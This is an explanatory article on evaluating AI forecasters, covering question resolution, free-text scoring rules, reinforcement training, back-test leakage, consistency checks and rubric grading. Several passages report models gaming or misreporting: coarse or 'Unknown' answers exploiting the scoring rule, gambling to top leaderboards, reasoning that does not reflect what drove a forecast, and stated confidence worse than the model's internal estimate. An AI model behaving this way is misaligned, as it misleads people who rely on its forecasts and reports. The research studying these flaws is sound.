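Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write and check the questions, has annulled about 8% of its questions. Bosse and colleagues claim a lower rate in their abstract, but the interval around their estimate includes 8%. The comparison also favours them because their questions ran for less than three months, whereas some on Metaculus stay open for years, so their sources have much longer to become unavailable.

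The annulment rate can also understate how many questions are unclear, because one expert can settle on an answer to a question that another would read differently. Before the outcomes were known, Bosse and colleagues asked outside forecasters to rate 149 of the questions. The forecasters rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, about twice the estimated annulment rate, and another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting.

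The 95% for correct resolution is more impressive, though a program that always answered "no" would have matched the recorded answer to 70.6% of the questions. Many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, and the institutions almost never did.

The agents had the most trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. If the United States had attacked Greenland, a search would show it. But finding no report of five new names on a US sanctions list proves little, because newspapers might not cover them and the agents struggled to search the official database. Gemini was also too willing to give an answer. Its three agents would have annulled no questions, and all five annulments came from Claude. On a question about whether a grants page had changed within certain dates, Gemini relied on the page's "last updated" label,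 while Claude either found archived copies from the period or reported that it couldn't verify the answer.

#### Starting from the answer

Chandak and colleagues based their questions on news articles that already contained the answers, so they did not have to find the answers later. To build OpenForesight, a set of questions for training forecasting models, they had one model write three questions about each of 248,321 articles and another model check the questions.

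| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write three questions per article | 744,963 |
| Remove invalid questions | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove questions that give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove questions with numerical answers | 62,279 |
| Remove events from before 2024 | 52,183 |

The first check rejected 60% of the questions, most often because the article did not settle the answer unambiguously. This rate is the best indication of how often the model failed to write a usable question. The 7% of questions that survived every step understates the model's performance, because later steps discarded many usable questions, including about 138,000 removed only because the model had written a better one from the same article.

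The writing model also revealed answers despite an explicit instruction not to. More than 40% of the questions selected as the best contained the answer word for word, and the checking model had to rewrite or reject them. A question written after the event can easily include information that nobody had beforehand.

Chandak and colleagues tested the finished set by giving a model each question together with its article, and it answered 95% correctly. This shows that the articles support the answers, but a person reading a question before the event might still have found it unclear. The researchers filtered the questions for their final test more strictly. They started with 1,000 from a stronger model, removed those that a model with web search couldn't answer and those about events that happened too early, and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 302.

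#### A question writer's view

Adler (2025), who leads the question team at the forecasting company Good Judgment, was much less impressed by the questions models write. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, he describes how a colleague wrote a detailed prompt asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for questions about Russia's war in Ukraine, and all four made serious mistakes.

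ChatGPT tended to write questions about action by the United Nations, although Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. Gemini's questions could be settled only if someone published exact casualty counts and positions to the exact kilometre. Claude set a 50% threshold for changes to sanctions but gave no way to measure them. Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting had ended, too late to help policymakers.

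Adler gives no count of good and bad questions and doesn't say which versions of the models he used. He acknowledges that he writes questions for a living and was pleased by the result. But his complaints are specific, and most of them concern a threshold, source or date that the question didn't specify properly.

The results from the automated systems are consistent with Adler's. He judged what models wrote in response to a prompt, while Bosse and colleagues discarded 89% of their questions before anyone evaluated the rest. They argue that models are better at spotting a bad question than at writing a good one. Their system also researched each subject on the web before writing questions, because earlier versions that didn't do this invented sources and produced questions about events that had already been postponed. A developer who asks a chatbot for ten questions and uses them all should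 expect results closer to Adler's.

#### When the reader changes the question

A model can also misread a question that somebody else wrote. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models questions from prediction markets with and without recent news. One was "Will MATS applications open in March?" Without the news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that had opened its applications in March before, and correctly answered "yes". With the news, it took MATS to be the Mid-America Trucking Show, because most of the articles were about that show, and answered "no". Karkar and Chopra call this "definition drift" and give examples of it, but they don't measure how often it happens.

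Spelling out the name would probably have prevented that mistake, but a definition is not always enough. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes a question about whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. Although the criteria contained rules for matching words in the lyrics, one model treated the question as being about a performer called Star and answered "no" with 75% confidence. The correct answer was "yes".

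A grader can catch this misreading by having the model restate the question before answering it. The answer alone wouldn't reveal it, because a "no" about a trucking show looks the same as a "no" about an academic programme.

### Precision and relevance

The main objection to precise criteria is that they replace what people want to know with something easier to check. *Systematizing Epistemics* gives the example of asking how many people caught COVID-19 in the first half of 2020. A count of reported cases would have settled the question, but forecasters would partly have been predicting how quickly governments could develop and distribute tests. Similarly, somebody in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play Othello better than any human. If nobody built one, the forecast would fail even though the technology was good enough.

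Automation can make this worse. Bosse and colleagues tell their agents that faithfulness to the original question is "desirable" but less important than quality, and tell them to move numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. They also ask for questions to which a reasonable forecaster would give a probability between 5% and 95%. This range is useful for comparing forecasters, because everyone gets a nearly certain question right. But it would exclude the questions about a death and about missiles, at 4% and 1%, and keep only the aircraft count, although a government would care far more about the other two.

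#### Several questions at once

One reply is to break the broad question into several narrow ones, as Tetlock and Gardner recommend in *Superforecasting*. The answers to the three questions about Taiwan are more informative together than any one alone. If the aircraft count rises and the other two answers are "no", China has increased the pressure without violence. Questions about trade restrictions, naval patrols and official talks would cover more of what the aircraft count misses.

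Answering every question in a cluster still doesn't settle whether tensions escalated overall. A rule could count three "yes" answers out of six as escalation, but it would give a new tariff the same weight as a missile attack. Weighting the questions differently would help, though people would disagree about the weights too. It is often better to report the separate answers and leave out the word "escalation". A single crisis could also turn all six answers to "yes", so they aren't six independent tests of the forecaster.

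#### Rules and principles

Another reply is to write fewer detailed rules and state the question's purpose. *Systematizing Epistemics* compares this with accounting. American standards rely on detailed rules, which make results predictable and depend less on the accountant's honesty, but every new financial product can create a loophole. International standards rely more on principles such as good faith and consistency, which can cover unforeseen cases, but only if people trust whoever applies them.

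Suppose Taiwan's defence ministry starts including small drones in its aircraft count in January. The total might double without any change in China's activity. If the only criterion is "use the ministry's total", the answer is "yes". If the writer adds that the question is about Chinese flights, not counting methods, the person resolving it has a reason to exclude the drones. A rule about drones would work just as well, but the writer would have had to think of drones in October.

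Under the essay's proposal, the intention behind a question decides how it resolves only when the wording is ambiguous. A commenter replies that people disagree about which wordings are clear, and doubts that flexible resolution can work beyond a small group of like-minded people. The commenter trusted the prediction market Polymarket less after what they saw as a change to the criteria for a question on a US election. This is a strong objection where people have money at stake. For scoring a model's answers, a sentence about each question's purpose takes almost no effort to write, and the grader can report separately any outcome that depended on it.

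### Who decides

Prediction markets already have people to settle unclear cases, and Kota describes two arrangements. At Kalshi, a regulated US market, staff compare each outcome with a source named beforehand and refer ambiguous cases to a committee. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. People challenge only about 1.5% of proposals. Holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on those, which takes another two to four days.

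A panel of experts can also answer questions that no published fact would settle. On 1 May 2027, five named specialists could vote on whether tensions in the Taiwan Strait had escalated since November. Their vote would give a definite answer and stay closer to the original sentence than the aircraft count does. A panel could also judge whether the Othello program had been possible. But "escalate" is still vague, and each specialist has to choose their own threshold. Forecasters are partly predicting the specialists' opinions, and a different panel might have voted the other way.

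Models are cheaper than panels, but they can be less accurate than the 95% that Bosse and colleagues reported. Kota tested three models on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved, giving all three the same articles, up to ten per question. The best model agreed with Kalshi on 82.4% of questions, and a vote among the three, weighted by their confidence, agreed on 83.4%. If the models had made independent errors, a simple majority vote should have reached about 91%, but they tended to fail on the same questions.

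Several differences probably explain the gap between the two studies. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions that an agent had rated as very easy to resolve. Their agents could also keep searching, while Kota's models had only the articles they received. When none of these articles reported that Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, all three models wrongly answered that he hadn't. Accuracy also varied by subject and was 92.9% on sport, 79.4% on politics and 58.0% on companies. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 59.0% overall.

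Agreement among the models was a good guide to which answers to trust, especially when they were also confident.

| Result of the vote | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All three agreed, with lower average confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota suggests accepting the first group automatically and sending the rest to people. Human resolvers would then handle 53% of the questions, on which the models were right only about 69% of the time. The boundary between high and lower confidence came from the same questions, so the 97.9% may not hold exactly on new ones.

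In another version, the three models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote. Accuracy was only 76.1%. The thesis reports that the models changed just 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. These counts don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers. Nearly all of the gap must have existed before the debate began, perhaps because this version used different prompts. The experiment gives no reason to add a debate, but it isn't good evidence that debate does harm.

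### Forecasts in existing prose

All these systems start with a question or write a new one. Scoring an essay by a model or a columnist instead requires finding the forecasts already in the text, making them precise without changing their meaning, and then resolving them. There is much less evidence on how well this works.

An early project, *i have a feeling trump will win* (2017), extracted explicit predictions about winners and losers from Twitter and combined them to forecast the results. Such predictions are easy to settle because an election or an awards ceremony has a set date and an official result. "Tensions are likely to escalate" has neither, so it needs much more conversion than "Trump will win".

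Language models can try to turn vague predictions into questions that can be settled. The programmer jonnyspicer published a prompt that instructs a model to find the predictions about AI in a text and restate them as clear statements that someone could resolve later. The prompt includes the year of the text, so that a phrase like "within a decade" has a deadline. The prompt alone doesn't show how well models do this, and a restated prediction may be more precise than what the author meant, just as a claim about profits may be more precise than what someone meant by "Tesla is very successful".

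Errors accumulate across the stages. Suppose, for illustration, that a model preserves the author's meaning in 90% of conversions. If the later stages did as well as Bosse and colleagues estimate for theirs, and errors at each stage were independent, about 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 82%, of the forecasts would be scored correctly. Nobody seems to have measured the first rate, which is probably the lowest of the three for vague sentences. A grader can ask a language model for criteria and a probability as soon as it answers, before anyone knows the outcome, whereas a grader working from a columnist's old articles can only guess what criteria the columnist would have accepted.

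## Scoring forecasts given in free text

A grader can score a forecast on a yes-or-no question with the ordinary Brier score once the outcome is known. A question such as "Who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine?" is harder to score because the forecaster supplies an answer as well as a probability. Suppose a model states the probability *q* that its answer is right, and the grader uses (*q* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that always gives an irrelevant answer such as "a teapot" with a probability of 0 gets a perfect score, because the probability is accurate even though the forecast is useless.

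Chandak and colleagues changed the score for their forecasting study so that such an answer earns nothing:

score = 1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right, or −*q*² if it is wrong

Higher is now better. The teapot scores 0, the right name at 60% scores 0.84, and a wrong name at 60% scores −0.36.

The rule comes from the version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over a fixed list of possible answers. Chandak and colleagues assume that a forecaster who names one answer gives all the others a probability of zero. If the named answer is right, the total is (1 − *q*)². If it is wrong, the total is 1 + *q*², because the forecaster gave the right answer a probability of zero. Subtracting each total from 1 gives the rule above. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) had already proposed an equivalent training reward, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the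 ordinary Brier score of the stated confidence.

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

E = *p*[1 − (*q* − 1)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*²

E = 2*pq* − *q*²

E = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

This is highest when *q* = *p*, so a model does best by stating the probability it holds. Its expected score is then *p*².

### Why coarse answers score well

Because *p*² rises with *p*, a model choosing between two names should give the more probable one, as the grader wants. But a model can also raise *p* by giving a less specific answer. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the scores assume that the grader accepts any true answer.

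| Answer | Probability of being right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Yulia Svyrydenko | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| A member of the governing party | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A human being | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scoring rule doesn't prevent vague answers from being marked correct, so the question has to specify how precise an answer must be. The sample question about Ukraine, for example, requires the person's full name as it appears in parliament's announcement. The model judge also has to reject answers that are less specific than the reference answer, as the instructions for answer matching require.

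It is easier to give a vague answer about a location than about a name. One test question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and the reference answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court. "London" is also true, and more probable. The criteria require the official name of the venue, so a careful judge would reject "London", but if the question asked only for "the location", the judge would have to decide whether to accept it. About 45% of the answers in OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues' training set, are people's names and another 20% are locations, which makes the set less vulnerable to vague answers than broader questions, such as what will happen in the Taiwan Strait.

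The answer "a human being" would also get no credit if the score compared its stated probability with its prior probability, as the score for claims in long answers does, but requiring a full name is much easier.

### OpenForecaster

Chandak and colleagues used their rule to train OpenForecaster 8B, which started as Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers. They trained it on the 52,183 OpenForesight questions, which cover events up to April 2025, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For each question, the model received up to five excerpts from news articles published at least a month before the question's resolution date and wrote eight forecasts. The training algorithm reinforced the forecasts that scored best.

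The paper compares three rewards. Rewarding accuracy alone made the model so overconfident that its average score fell below zero, which is worse than always giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Rewarding only the free-text Brier score improved both the model's accuracy and its probabilities, but about 40% of the time the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence.

This happens because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.01, so the model gains almost nothing by looking for one. Adding a point for a right answer raises the expected reward to 0.11, and the best probability to state is still 10% because the extra point doesn't depend on *q*. With this combined reward, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy rose further, and the Brier score stayed as good. A name with a stated probability of 10% is more useful than "Unknown" if readers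 see the probability too. The extra point also raises the expected reward for coarse answers, so it doesn't discourage them.

The final test had 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, from news outlets that had supplied no training questions. OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about fifteen times its size. OpenForecaster was right more often than Qwen3-235B but a little less often than some of the other large models. GPT-OSS-120B did clearly better than OpenForecaster on 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All the comparison models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how a small specialized model would compare with the models of 2026.

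Training on yes-or-no questions hardly helped with free-text ones. In a smaller experiment, training on 20,000 free-text questions raised the average score from −0.009 to 0.086, while training on the same number of yes-or-no questions raised it only to 0.004. Judging how likely someone else's answer is to be right is evidently a different skill from coming up with an answer. Even 0.086 is a modest score, which a calibrated forecaster would average by being 29% sure of every answer.

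### Which scoring rule to train on

All proper scoring rules give the best expected score to an honest probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with different proper rules produces the same forecaster. They trained GPT-OSS-120B with five different rules on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions.

The rules differ in which mistakes they weight most heavily. Suppose an event happens, and one forecast gave it 2% while another gave it 10%. The Brier scores differ by 0.15 and the logarithmic scores by 1.6. For forecasts of 40% and 60%, the differences are 0.20 and 0.41. A model trained with the logarithmic rule therefore learns much more about the low end of the scale. The beta family lets a designer choose which probabilities to emphasize. For example, Beta(2,8) emphasizes low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasizes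 those near 50%. The spherical rule divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), where *p* is the forecast.

The table shows results on 965 new questions. It uses the ordinary Brier score, where lower is better. Always answering 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would score 0.204.

| Rule used in training | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
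| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Training on any of the five rules helped, and four of them gave similar results. Beta(8,8) barely reduced the calibration error, probably because most of these events were unlikely and the rule hardly distinguishes between low probabilities.

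Turtel and colleagues also estimated why the forecasts improved. The model trained on the logarithmic rule had less random variation between its forecasts than the other trained models, while the forecasts of the model trained on the Brier rule contained more information about the outcomes. Averaging several forecasts removes random variation, so the Brier rule may be the better choice for a developer who can do that. The evidence is thin because Turtel and colleagues trained most of the models only once, and they didn't test free-text answers. When they repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs with three random starting points, the small differences in overall scores were unstable, but the differences in random variation and information remained.

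#### When training undoes the rule

A standard step in GRPO, the training algorithm, can cancel the incentive for honesty. GRPO samples a group of forecasts for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its standard version also divides each score's distance from the average by the group's standard deviation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that this division can change the probability the model learns to state. The effect is approximately to divide each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation the group's scores would have if that outcome occurred.

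Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the sampled forecasts all lie close to 70%. Under the Brier rule, the spread of their scores is proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and to 0.7 if it doesn't. Training then pulls the forecasts towards

(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 84%

As the forecasts rise, the two spreads become more unequal and the target rises too, so the model's forecasts move towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can go in other directions. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most probable was correct, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. They left the division out, as Chandak and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues had done.

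Ye and colleagues' own system searches for news and forecasts the same event on several dates. It must divide its probability among outcomes listed in advance, so it can't give a coarse answer, but it also can't give an answer that isn't on the list. On events from March to May 2026, training raised how often its top choice was correct from 41.6% to 50.5%, and lowered its Brier score, summed over all outcomes, from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, so the untrained model's probabilities were only a little better than uniform, although its top choice was correct nearly twice as often as a random choice would have been.

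### What the stated probability leaves out

A model trained on forecasts can still give probabilities that are too high. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which was trained on OpenForesight by Eternis, a company that employs some of the researchers. The model's answers were right about 37% of the time, but its average confidence was about 50%. Answers given with about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

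They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether its answer will turn out to be right. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model has a better estimate than the one it gives. But the probe and the stated probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, each with an AUROC of about 0.76. Adjusting the stated probabilities to match past results, so that "93%" becomes 70%, might have corrected them just as well as the probe did.

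The evidence is stronger for another model, GLM-4.5-Air. A probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for its stated confidence, so the activations contained information about its errors that the stated probabilities left out.

The Eternis model's written reasoning did not reliably show what had influenced its forecasts. Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the model's prompt. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. When they inserted a fabricated article instead, the model accepted it and openly cited it on 81% of questions.

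Most of the answers from a larger version of the model seemed to be fixed before it reasoned. On 67% of the questions, the answer it gave when forced to respond immediately matched its usual answer after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. A grader who rewards a persuasive explanation may therefore be rewarding text that had little effect on the forecast.

### Testing on past events

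Waiting for events is slow, so researchers usually test forecasters on questions that have already resolved and try to hide everything published since the forecast date. This is called back-testing, and the answer can still leak into the material the forecaster sees. Sarfati and colleagues found that the 8B model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when its news excerpts mentioned the correct answer, and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. An excerpt that mentions the answer may give the result away, or it may legitimately name the eventual winner as one of the candidates.

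Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways a back-test can give away the answer in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Sometimes a question's inclusion in the test is enough. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model given this question in a 2025 back-test can work out that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have been settled yet. In one dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early and needed no forecasting for this kind of reason. In another, at least 10% were trivial once a model knew when they had resolved.

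Search engines leak information too. A web page can change after its stated publication date, and the ranking of results reflects what people have cared about since. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with COVID-19.

A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also unreliable. GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, denied knowing about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting.

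Chandak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the pitfalls paper, avoided the most obvious leaks. They took articles from fixed monthly archives instead of a search engine, used none from the last month before each resolution date, and tested only on events after the release of the model they trained. Training made the model worse at forecasting until they removed questions that gave away their own answers.

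#### Skewed sets of questions

Questions written from old news can also give away their answers, because newspapers report what happened and seldom what didn't. One question in such a dataset asks whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

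Sets of questions from other sources can be lopsided as well. In the forecasting test ForecastBench, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts, according to a table that Paleka and colleagues reproduce from the ForecastBench paper. The mix of questions can even determine which forecaster scores best. Suppose half the questions are about events that happen half the time, and the other half are about disasters that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who perfectly predicts which disasters happen but always answers 50% on the other questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. One who always answers 5% on the disasters but lowers the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better average, 0.099, although predicting the disasters would be far more valuable.

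When many questions depend on the same event, a forecaster can improve its chance of ranking first by gambling. Suppose every answer depends on who wins a toss-up election. An honest forecaster gives 50% throughout and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1. That averages 0.5, which is worse, but gives the gambler an even chance of coming first. In a ranking of many models, the leader may simply have guessed the winner. Testing on several separate periods makes that less likely.

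### Comparisons with human forecasters

Claims that language models forecast as well as people go back to at least 2024, but much of the evidence is hard to interpret. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people's forecasts are public. A model that finds the market price and repeats it will match the crowd without any forecasting skill. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest giving the model the market price and measuring how much the model's forecast improves on that price. This is also fairer, because human forecasters can see the price too.

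More recent results mostly compare models with one another. On the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated automatically, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Always answering 29%, the share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored about 0.21, so all three had forecasting skill. Breaking questions into smaller ones improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132 on one set. But these results include no human scores for comparison, and a score of 0.134 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were.

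Sarfati and colleagues write that trained models can rival or surpass human forecasters, and cite Chandak and colleagues as part of their evidence. But Chandak and colleagues compare their model, OpenForecaster, with other models, not with people. To support the claim, researchers would need to have people and models answer the same questions on the same day, before the outcomes were known, and report whether either group could see the market price. Free-text questions would be a particularly good test because prediction markets rarely offer a crowd forecast that either group could copy.

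### Checks that need no outcome

Some errors in a forecast show up before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election, at least one of those numbers is too high, because only one party can win. A forecaster who bet at those prices would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats won and 60 cents for the same ticket on the Republicans. The forecaster would spend $1.20 and get back at most $1.

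*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores inconsistent forecasts by the profit a trader could guarantee from them whatever the outcome. The trading rules make errors near 0% and 100% count more. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Giving them 89% and 1% scores about 0.057, although each pair's sum is ten points off 100%.

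They used ten rules of probability, seven of which appear in the table. The last two columns show how closely a forecaster's inconsistency correlated with its Brier score, on questions from forecasting websites and on questions generated from news. A high correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, so consistency is evidence of skill.

| What the probabilities must satisfy | Does always answering 50% pass? | Websites | News |
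|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A and B) lies between P(A) + P(B) − 1 and the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
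| P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. On the news questions, the three it fails are the three most closely related to accuracy. This makes sense, because passing the other seven takes no forecasting skill. However, the sample was small and all the models date from 2024. Part of the correlation must also come from stronger models being better in general.

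A forecaster can pass the full set of consistency checks while knowing nothing about the world. For example, it could give every single event 50%, treat all events as independent and multiply the probabilities for combinations. Paleka and colleagues also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. Consistency checks are therefore useful for finding bad forecasters, but consistency would make a poor training target.

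The main advantage of checking whether a model's forecasts contradict each other is that nobody has to wait for the questions to resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 checks from them, which anyone can run now. Chandak and colleagues ran these checks on OpenForecaster. In their main text, they report 44% fewer violations, measured by the profit a trader could make from the contradictions, but the average improvement in their detailed results is 15%. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% rose by 46%.

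The same idea would help with coarse answers in free text. If a model gives Svyrydenko a 60% chance of becoming prime minister, it must give at least a 60% chance that a woman will. Asking for both would show whether the model's probabilities are consistent across levels of detail, but not which level the reader needed.

### Several guesses and long forecasts

The free-text rule accepts only one answer and assumes that the forecaster gives no chance to any other, which is usually false. A model might give one candidate a 50% chance and another 30%. Chandak and colleagues say that the model should ideally report every guess, but they leave this for later work.

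The mathematics extends easily. If the guesses have stated probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, then

score = 2 × (probability given to the right answer) − Σ *q*ᵢ²

One way to score a free-text forecast is to let the forecaster name several answers and give each a probability *p*ᵢ. The score is twice the probability given to the right answer, minus the sum of *p*ᵢ² over all the answers named. The first term is zero if the right answer isn't among them. An honest forecaster's expected score is the sum of *p*ᵢ², so a forecaster who gives two candidates probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 raises it from 0.25 to 0.34 by naming both instead of only the likelier one.

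Matching is harder, because the formula works only if at most one guess can be right. Suppose a model lists "Yulia Svyrydenko" and "the economy minister, Svyrydenko", each at 60%, and the grader scores them as separate guesses. The model doubles its expected score from 0.36 to 0.72 by repeating itself. Guesses can also overlap without meaning the same thing, as "Svyrydenko" and "a woman" do. A grader would have to compare the guesses with one another as well as with the reference answer, and decide how to score any that overlap.

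A long forecast in prose combines all these problems, and there is no accepted method for scoring one. Chandak and colleagues exclude such forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. In a page about the Taiwan Strait, for example, a writer might predict more military flights, say that a blockade would become more likely if talks failed, and explain why neither side wants a war. A grader could score each prediction separately, but the writer chose them and could have filled the page with safe ones. If the talks succeed, nobody can score the prediction about the blockade. The explanation may be the most valuable part for a government, but no outcome will directly show whether it is right.

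If the grader fixed the questions instead of extracting them, the writer would have less freedom. The grader could then score the forecasts that readers make on those questions after reading the page, as in Band, Li and colleagues' work on linguistic calibration. But a reader who already knew the subject could forecast well after reading a useless page, so the grader would also need forecasts from similar readers who hadn't seen it.

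## Rubrics and agreement between judges

A grader can use a rubric to mark a page of prose when there is no reference answer or later outcome to check it against. The rubric replaces the hard question of how good the page is with a list of smaller questions.

### From one answer to many judgements

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, test how well language models do the work of software engineers. One question concerns SimpleLogin, a program that forwards email, and asks why replies sometimes reach the wrong user. A full answer has to do three things:

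1. Show that two contacts can have the same reply address, and that the program then picks whichever one it finds first.
2. Trace several replies to one address that end up with different users.
3. Observe at least one reply that matches no contact, and describe how it bounces.

GPT-5.4 ran the program, gave two contacts the same address and sent four test replies. That covered the first two rubric items, but GPT-5.4 never tried a reply with no match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the cause but traced only one reply, and scored 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro read the code without running it and scored 0.33.

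The model judge marks each criterion yes or no, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them, so all three models failed. This rule makes sense if an incomplete answer is useless, but it also means a single mistake by the judge can fail a perfect answer.

Other rubrics add up points, and some subtract points for harmful or misleading content:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties) / maximum possible points

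*PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to score answers to 282 questions that patients and relatives sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Cancer doctors in specialist training wrote the rubrics, which have 3,130 criteria in total. Suppose one rubric has criteria worth 5, 3, 3 and 1 points and a penalty of 3. An answer that meets the 5-point criterion and one 3-point criterion but incurs the penalty scores (5 + 3 − 3)/12, or 42%.

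### What an empty answer can earn

One person told the helpline that her husband had severe pain and asked about options for managing it. Suppose a chatbot replies, "All treatments carry risks, so discuss them with your doctor." The table shows how this reply would score on three invented criteria.

| Criterion | Does the reply earn the point? |
|---|---|
| Discusses risks adequately | It depends on what the judge considers adequate |
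| Mentions that treatment has risks | Yes |
| Names at least two side effects of opioid painkillers | No |

The word "adequately" is vague, so two judges can read the same reply and disagree without either making a mistake. The second criterion is clear, but nearly any reply would meet it. A useful criterion has to be clear and hard to meet without relevant knowledge. Even the third would accept a bare list of side effects, so its author might add a separate criterion on how to treat one of them.

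*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Handshake AI that writes rubrics automatically and checks them for this fault. Its instructions require each criterion to test one thing, state what counts as a pass and make sense on its own. A model then writes deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss. Another model, which sees only the question and the answer, lists the defects, and the system turns them into new criteria. Finally, the system deletes any criterion that, according to a model judge, an evasive or weak answer could satisfy, and any that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's.

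The system's finished rubrics came closer than any rival method's to ranking answers as experts' rubrics did, by a margin of 9%. This suggests that the system finds many of the things experts look for, but experts' rubrics can also have gaps.

Judges usually reject an answer that has no content. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) replaced students' answers to science questions with fixed text such as "solution" or "I don't know". The judge, the open model Qwen 2.5-72B, rejected more than 90% of these, though a fluent paragraph of generalities would be a harder test. In some of the failures, the judge gave the student credit for an explanation that appeared only in the reference answer.

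### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa is a common form of the chance-corrected scale mentioned earlier, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

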